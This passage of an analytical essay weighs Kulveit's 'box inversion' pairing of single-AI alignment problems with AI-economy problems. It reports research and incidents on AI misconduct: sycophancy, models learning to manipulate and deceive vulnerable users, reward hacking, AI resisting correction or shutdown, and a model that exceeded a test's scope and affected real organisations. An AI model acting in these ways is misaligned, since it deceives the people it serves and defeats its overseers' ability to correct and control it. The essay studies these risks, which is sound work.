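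Manipulation by a single AI plausibly corresponds to manipulation in an economy of AI services. A single AI can learn to influence the person whose approval guides it. In an economy, customers' choices decide which services survive, so the survivors will tend to be good at influencing customers. In both cases, people rely on human judgement to keep AI useful, and the AI can change that judgement.

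The differences are mostly about power and consent. An operator can shut the AI off, whereas a customer can only stop using it. An AI that manipulates its operator works against its developer, but an addictive service may be exactly what its developer intended. Because customers like the service, Drexler expects "potentially intractable questions" about values and policy. Even a perfect method for preventing deception would not settle whether adults should be allowed to choose a chatbot that flatters them.

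### The flattering GPT-4o

Both problems appeared in one product in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The new version praised users so freely, and endorsed so many bad ideas, that OpenAI withdrew it within days. In early May, the company explained that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the signal that limited excessive agreement and flattery. Some expert testers had felt that something was off, but OpenAI released the update because the formal evaluations looked good and users in a trial liked it.

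In the single-agent view, this is a model that learned to please its raters instead of helping them. In the economic view, customers' approval shaped the product twice, first through the training reward and then through the decision to release it.

ChatGPT users have proposed both explanations themselves. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that some blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly, though they made up only about 0.05% of the discussion. Many others suspected a deliberate business decision to keep people engaged. In response, some users stopped conversing with the AI and used it only for practical tasks, which is a small sign that market pressure can work against sycophancy. But one user warned, "Out of loneliness, you begin accepting it."

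GPT-4o illustrates the shared mechanism well but is a weak test of the mapping. Users' ratings were used directly in training, so the customers were also partly the operators. The two descriptions therefore applied to the same problem, and no inversion was needed to get from one to the other.

The remedies still differ, because OpenAI could restore the previous version of its model for everyone, while nobody can return a market to an earlier state. Customers may not want such a fix, though. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o altogether in August 2025, so many users protested that the company restored it for paying customers within days.

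### Training on what users like

Williams and Carroll (2024) had already studied this kind of training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They used reinforcement learning with simulated users, in settings that resembled ordinary chatbot use. The models reliably learned extreme forms of manipulation and deception. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else.

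Spot checks can easily miss this. If 2% of users are vulnerable and a reviewer reads one conversation with each of 50 random users, the chance that none of them is vulnerable is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. Williams and Carroll found that two natural remedies, further safety training and using AI judges to filter the training data, backfired in some settings. Their experiment used simulated users, so it shows what such training can produce but doesn't measure how often real products go wrong.

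*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) describes an experiment that trained models to be warm, a quality customers like, without using user ratings. The warm models gave wrong answers more often than the originals, by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions and by 11.0 points when the user also stated a mistaken belief. So roughly 3.4 points of the larger gap came from agreeing with the user, and the rest came from a general loss of accuracy. If warmth sells, competition could produce this effect without anyone training on user feedback.

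Researchers still dispute how much of ordinary sycophancy comes from human feedback. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports that earlier research found sycophancy in models before any RLHF, but that the result did not replicate on OpenAI's base models.

The answer may depend on the kind of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measures "regressive" sycophancy, in which a model abandons a correct answer because the user objects, separately from "social" sycophancy, in which it excessively protects the user's self-image. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* cites a study of 11 models that protected the user's self-image an average of 45 percentage points more than people do. In 48% of moral conflicts, the models sided with whichever party the user was. The same study found that the datasets developers use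 to teach models human preferences reward social sycophancy. Social sycophancy looks more like an addictive service than a plot against an operator, because users enjoy it.

### Two readers, two pairings

In 2022, two people who had discussed CAIS with both Drexler and Kulveit compared advanced AI to an economy and matched seductive and addictive services with another possible counterpart, reward hacking. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure was for, as the cheating agents in Vaid's experiments did. On this reading, customers' choices are a faulty measure of what is good for them, and an addictive service exploits the fault.

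Both pairings are reasonable, and they partly overlap. Manipulating an operator is a form of reward hacking when the operator gives the reward. But reward hacking is much broader, since it also includes exploiting a faulty software test. The services would also fit among the molochs. For example, the language models in *Moloch's Bargain* were competing and learning to appeal to people at the expense of the truth.

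Inverting a point through a circle twice returns it to where it started, but matching these problems twice may not. Someone could start with operator manipulation, follow Kulveit to addictive services, then follow the 2022 reading back and arrive at reward hacking. *Box inversion hypothesis* claims only a partial match, so this doesn't refute it, but it does suggest that named problems are the wrong units for a one-to-one match. Finer properties, such as "the system can influence its own judge", might match more cleanly, but someone would have to list them.

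There may also be more than one map. A commenter on Kulveit's 2023 post proposed several more inversions. One paired government control of AI development with an AI whose thoughts people observe and control. The commenter added that "there are different symmetries here". If so, two readers could each apply a valid transformation and reach different counterparts for the same concept.

How much this disagreement matters depends on what the mapping is for. As a source of ideas, the mapping may even benefit, because each pairing leads to a different remedy worth trying. The pairing with manipulation suggests protecting the customer's judgement, for example with independent advice or a waiting period before a purchase. The pairing with reward hacking suggests a better measure, such as asking customers a month later whether they are glad they used the service.

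The mismatch is a bigger problem when the mapping is used to carry over solutions. A researcher who has solved operator manipulation needs to know whether the same solution works for addictive services, and it may not if their closer counterpart is reward hacking. Kulveit's translation exercise could show how serious this is if several people who know both fields translated the same list of problems independently, then counted how often they chose the same counterpart.

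## Corrigible AI and the security services of an AI economy

The last of Kulveit's four pairs matches the problem of keeping a powerful AI open to correction with the problem of protecting people from a powerful AI economy. He calls this the "hard core" of safety. He matched the two in a single line in 2020, then in 2023 called that line "hilariously inadequate" and tried again.

### Why an AI might not accept correction

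A corrigible AI lets the people responsible for it correct it, change it and shut it down. MIRI researchers Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky regard this trait as "anti-natural", and Kulveit paraphrases their reasoning in terms of selection. Almost any task in a complicated world rewards an AI for modelling that world accurately, using abstractions, updating its beliefs and planning, so very different training runs should all produce these abilities. The same is not true of serving humans. Designing chips and trading shares, for example, both reward planning, but neither rewards an AI for letting people shut it down before it finishes.

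If people want AI to be corrigible, they have to select for corrigibility, and the selection has to keep working as AI grows more powerful. This is demanding but not obviously impossible, since breeders turned wolves into dogs by selecting for friendliness. However, wolves could never overrule their breeders, whereas a powerful AI might be able to overrule people.

Kulveit says that most of the hope lies in a "corrigibility basin". The first corrigible AIs would make sure that their successors are corrigible too. Small errors would then shrink from one generation to the next, as a ball near the bottom of a bowl rolls back to the centre. In a toy version, let eₙ be the size of the flaw in generation n, with

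eₙ₊₁ = k × eₙ

In ten generations, a flaw of 10% shrinks to about 1% if k is 0.8 and grows to about 62% if k is 1.2. An AI that mostly accepts correction might push k below 1 by reporting its successor's faults. But if its flaw is a mistaken idea of what counts as legitimate correction, it could faithfully pass that idea on.

This is becoming a practical question, because AI already does part of the work of building its successors. A critic quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) complains that Anthropic's model Claude now leads 26% of AI development tasks. METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). But METR thought it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early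 warning threshold for automated research.

Kulveit adds two other ways to fail. The rest of the AI could overpower, erase or mislead the part that takes people's wishes into account. Or that part could succeed in the wrong way, by changing people until they approve of whatever the AI is doing.

### Defences around humanity

In Kulveit's reading of CAIS, the counterpart of corrigibility is the problem of setting up security services, which form the walls in his picture of humanity in a box. The security services have to ensure that nobody creates a service to destroy the world, that nothing can subvert or overpower them, and that people stay safe.

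Drexler thinks such walls could hold, mainly because he expects superintelligent services to come before any superintelligent agent. A dangerous agent would then arrive in a world already equipped to resist it, whereas in the classic story it appears in a world that has nothing comparable. He distinguishes "supercapabilities", which are enormous by present standards, from "superpowers", which an agent has only if it far outmatches everyone else. An AI that could break into any of today's computers has a supercapability, but it has no superpower if equally good AI has already secured the computers that matter.

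The preparation starts with simulated contests in which some AI systems design attacks and others design defences. The contests can favour the attackers' methods while giving the defenders far more resources, to show how large an advantage the defence needs. People would then deploy the defences in advance, with plenty of resources to spare. They would monitor for physical capabilities that could do harm, so they wouldn't have to read every AI's intentions.

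If this works, the world can tolerate superintelligent agents that don't share our values without anyone first making them corrigible. A developer alone with one superintelligence has no such outside help. But Drexler's plan needs a long, uncontested head start, and he sets aside the politics of getting one. He admits that his sketch raises more questions than it can cover, including what constitution and laws such a world would have.

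Kulveit worries that the arrangement might not stay stable. The rest of the economy could overpower the security services, and then crush people or make them irrelevant. The services could become a totalitarian dictatorship that forces or manipulates people into "approval dances". Or they could evolve into something so far from human that nobody understands what is going on.

Kulveit thinks many people already fear some of these outcomes. Calls for treaties and international regulators are, in effect, calls for security services, while some people who want AI to be freely distributed worry about dictatorship. A commenter on his 2023 post thought global coordination was necessary for anyone who wants to stay alive and keep some freedom. Coordination would help against the first outcome but could make dictatorship more likely, since a worldwide authority has no rival to check it.

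Two of the outcomes closely match the dangers on the corrigible AI side. An economy can overpower its security services much as an AI's other parts can overpower its concern for humans, and the approval dances resemble an AI that changes people until they approve. Incomprehensible security services fit better with the AI whose concepts nobody can interpret, which belongs to the pair about ontologies and service catalogues.

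Solving corrigibility would help with security services, because AI would run them and people would need to be able to correct it. But this uses the solution as a component rather than translating it. It also leaves open who gets to correct the AI, which matters because a dictator would want a perfectly corrigible police force.

Another 2023 commenter listed ways to do without the walls. People could flee from an unaligned AI at the speed of light, or upload themselves into nanorobots on a meteorite. The commenter remarked that "becoming small is equal to becoming far", which fits the geometry. With r = 1, a distant circle that stretches from 100 to 102 along a ray maps to a circle about 0.0002 across. But both plans assume that the AI doesn't follow or search, which inversion gives no reason to expect. The same commenter also imagined an AI built around a human mind to augment it, and paired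 this with a network of AI users who keep each other in check.

### Systems that nobody can switch off

The pair Kulveit chose from GPT-4's suggestions is about shutdown. In one case, a superintelligent AI puts its own survival first and resists shutdown or modification. In the other, interacting AI systems accidentally create feedback loops that make their ecosystem resistant to change, even if no single system tries to preserve itself.

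The second half is easy to believe. Suppose thousands of companies rely on one automated payment service, which itself relies on several of them. The service may accept a shutdown command at once, but nobody dares to give one because wages would stop.

So the two problems look alike to someone trying to shut the system down, but they have different causes, and the analogy finds a real problem without supplying its solution. Training an AI to accept shutdown doesn't help with the payment service, which can already be switched off without resistance. A spare service that can take over would help there, but having a spare wouldn't make a superintelligence any more willing to stop.

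### People with 0.6% of the income

Kulveit thinks an economy that serves humans is unnatural in the long run, in much the same way that corrigibility is. In 2023 he put the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, at about 60% in developed countries. This gives people enough economic power to keep the economy reasonably well aligned with them. He then asked what would happen if the share fell a hundredfold, to 0.6%.

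Workers wouldn't necessarily be poor. If output also grew a hundredfold, their total earnings would stay the same, since 0.6% of 100 is the same as 60% of 1. But their wages would buy only a tiny part of what the economy makes, so companies would have little reason to care what they want.

The labour share also leaves out what people own. Scott Alexander raises this objection to his own argument in *Ascended Economy?*, where he imagines companies with robot workers, software managers and automated investors. The first companies had to sell to humans, later ones sell to those companies, and human shareholders ultimately own them all. So the economy should keep serving people unless a closed loop forms by accident. In his example, one company turns steel into mining robots and another uses mining robots to produce steel, so the two could trade with each other forever without a human customer.

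Alexander sees a subtler danger in long chains of companies. Every layer of companies may miss its customers' wishes by a little, and a hundred layers up the total error could be large, unless the small errors cancel out. Suppose each layer is off by one degree. If all the errors are in the same direction, the hundredth layer is off by 100 degrees and works slightly against people. If their directions are random, it is typically off by only about 10 degrees. The argument therefore holds only if something pushes every layer in the same direction.

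Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that competition supplies it. People keep economies, cultures and states roughly aligned with human interests both explicitly, for example by voting or boycotting a company, and implicitly, because these systems can't run without human work. Once AI can do the work, the implicit protection disappears and the explicit kind weakens too. A strike, for instance, has little effect on a company that can replace the strikers with software.

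Several incentives drive the change. Companies that keep strict human oversight fall behind faster rivals, as in the production web story. Copying an AI requires only computing power, while training a human expert takes years. Employers must pay minimum wages and social security contributions for people, but there are few equivalents for AI. Once people expect AI to take over a skill, they invest less in learning it, which makes the takeover more likely.

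The damage also spreads between societal systems, and none of it requires an AI that plots to seize power. Companies that profit from automation can spend the money on influencing policy and public opinion, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens. People might stay rich while they lose influence, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some people can't afford necessities.

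Drexler rejects one step of the argument, that competition will push people to hand strategic control to AI. He accepts that some tactical decisions will be too fast for people, but says that people can still choose quickly from excellent strategies prepared by AI, and that senior decision makers will want to keep that control. He may be right that people will make the final choice, but an executive who picks one of five plans has real control only if whoever selected the five can be trusted.

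*Gradual Disempowerment* also casts doubt on Kulveit's 2020 proposal that some solutions translate. He and his colleagues write that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is "not sufficient", and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. A corrigibility method might still have a counterpart for institutions, but someone would have to invent it.

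In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the feedback loops in this account only make things worse, so that society slides towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". People interpret a new technology and organise for or against it, which can change its course. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers' belief that a bank will fail makes it fail. By the same logic, fear of losing work to AI could start a political conflict long before the labour share has fallen far.

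Kulveit and colleagues did consider resistance, but they expect economic pressure to spread into politics and culture and undermine it. Timing then matters a lot, because workers who organise while companies still need them have leverage that they will lack later. Jedlička's criticism gives reason to think a smooth, unopposed decline is less likely. The outcome could still be bad, since he expects that fear of advanced AI could itself cause some of the worst disruption.

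### Yudkowsky's objection

In a 2022 comment on the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group's agenda, Yudkowsky argued that the boundary between developers and their one AI differs in kind from every other. The comment wasn't about box inversion, but his reasons bear directly on whether solutions carry over. He wrote that nobody has a reasonable plan for building a very smart system that won't kill everyone. Stopping a lab employee from selling the code and getting governments to cooperate are also serious problems, he said, but the skills involved are "mostly unrelated on a technical level". He suspected that people draw analogies between the two kinds of problem because the institutional ones look more solvable.

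A person could accept that the problems correspond and still agree with all of this. An expert on treaties may immediately recognise the difficulty of corrigibility but not know how to change a network's weights.

Kulveit guessed that the real disagreement was about continuity. In his view, Yudkowsky pictures a sharp line between AI that is too weak to help with alignment and AI that kills everyone. Kulveit expects mostly gradual change. The most powerful AI would then be much weaker than the rest of the world, which would fight back, and people could often notice trouble in time to slow down. Safety would depend on the whole ecosystem, including its ability to coordinate against creating unbounded superintelligent agents. He conceded that he would be much more pessimistic about his own work if he expected change to be more discrete.

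Others in the thread doubted that this was the crux. One had reacted much as Yudkowsky did and didn't think continuity explained that reaction. Another complained that Kulveit had bundled several independent assumptions, such as that AI will improve slowly and that a model can be weak enough to be safe yet strong enough to help with alignment. Kulveit replied that he had deliberately skipped steps, and listed some of the questions he had passed over, including whether AI will do much of the coordinating between companies and countries, and whether it makes a difference to the technical problem if 300 or 30,000 people work on it.

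These are reasons to think that the ecosystem matters, but they don't show that methods for governing it resemble methods for training a network. Yudkowsky's point about skills therefore still stands even if Kulveit is right about continuity. The point is weaker when applied to Drexler's security services, because they are themselves advanced software. An engineer who can show that a superintelligent defence system won't turn on its users has learned something about how to make other AI safe.

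### Where most of the risk lies

In October 2023, Kulveit guessed, without giving numbers, that the ecosystem versions of the problems account for most of the "unmitigated" existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster that remains after present efforts to reduce it. He was fairly optimistic that known techniques could get a roughly human-level AI "almost aligned" with the company developing it.

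Evidence from 2026 gives his optimism only limited support. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company still raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

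Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that argument in METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions. According to Mowshowitz, METR questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

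A test by the UK government's AI Security Institute went worse. The institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. A model that does this in about a fifth of runs isn't "almost aligned" in that setting, but the setting was chosen to test hacking, so the result is weak evidence of how often ordinary use goes wrong.

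None of this measures the risk from an AI economy, but it still affects Kulveit's guess, because he was comparing shares of the remaining risk. Suppose the ecosystem problems contribute 6 units of unmitigated risk and the single-agent problems contribute 2, so the ecosystem's share is 75%. If alignment techniques work less well than he hoped, and the single-agent problems contribute 8 units, the ecosystem's share drops to 43% even though the economy is no safer.

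Kulveit's optimism also extends only to roughly human-level AI, and he still worried about the long run. He wrote that people can easily select for what they want at present because they are powerful compared with AI. More capable models would weaken that advantage inside a company, just as a falling labour share would weaken it in the economy.
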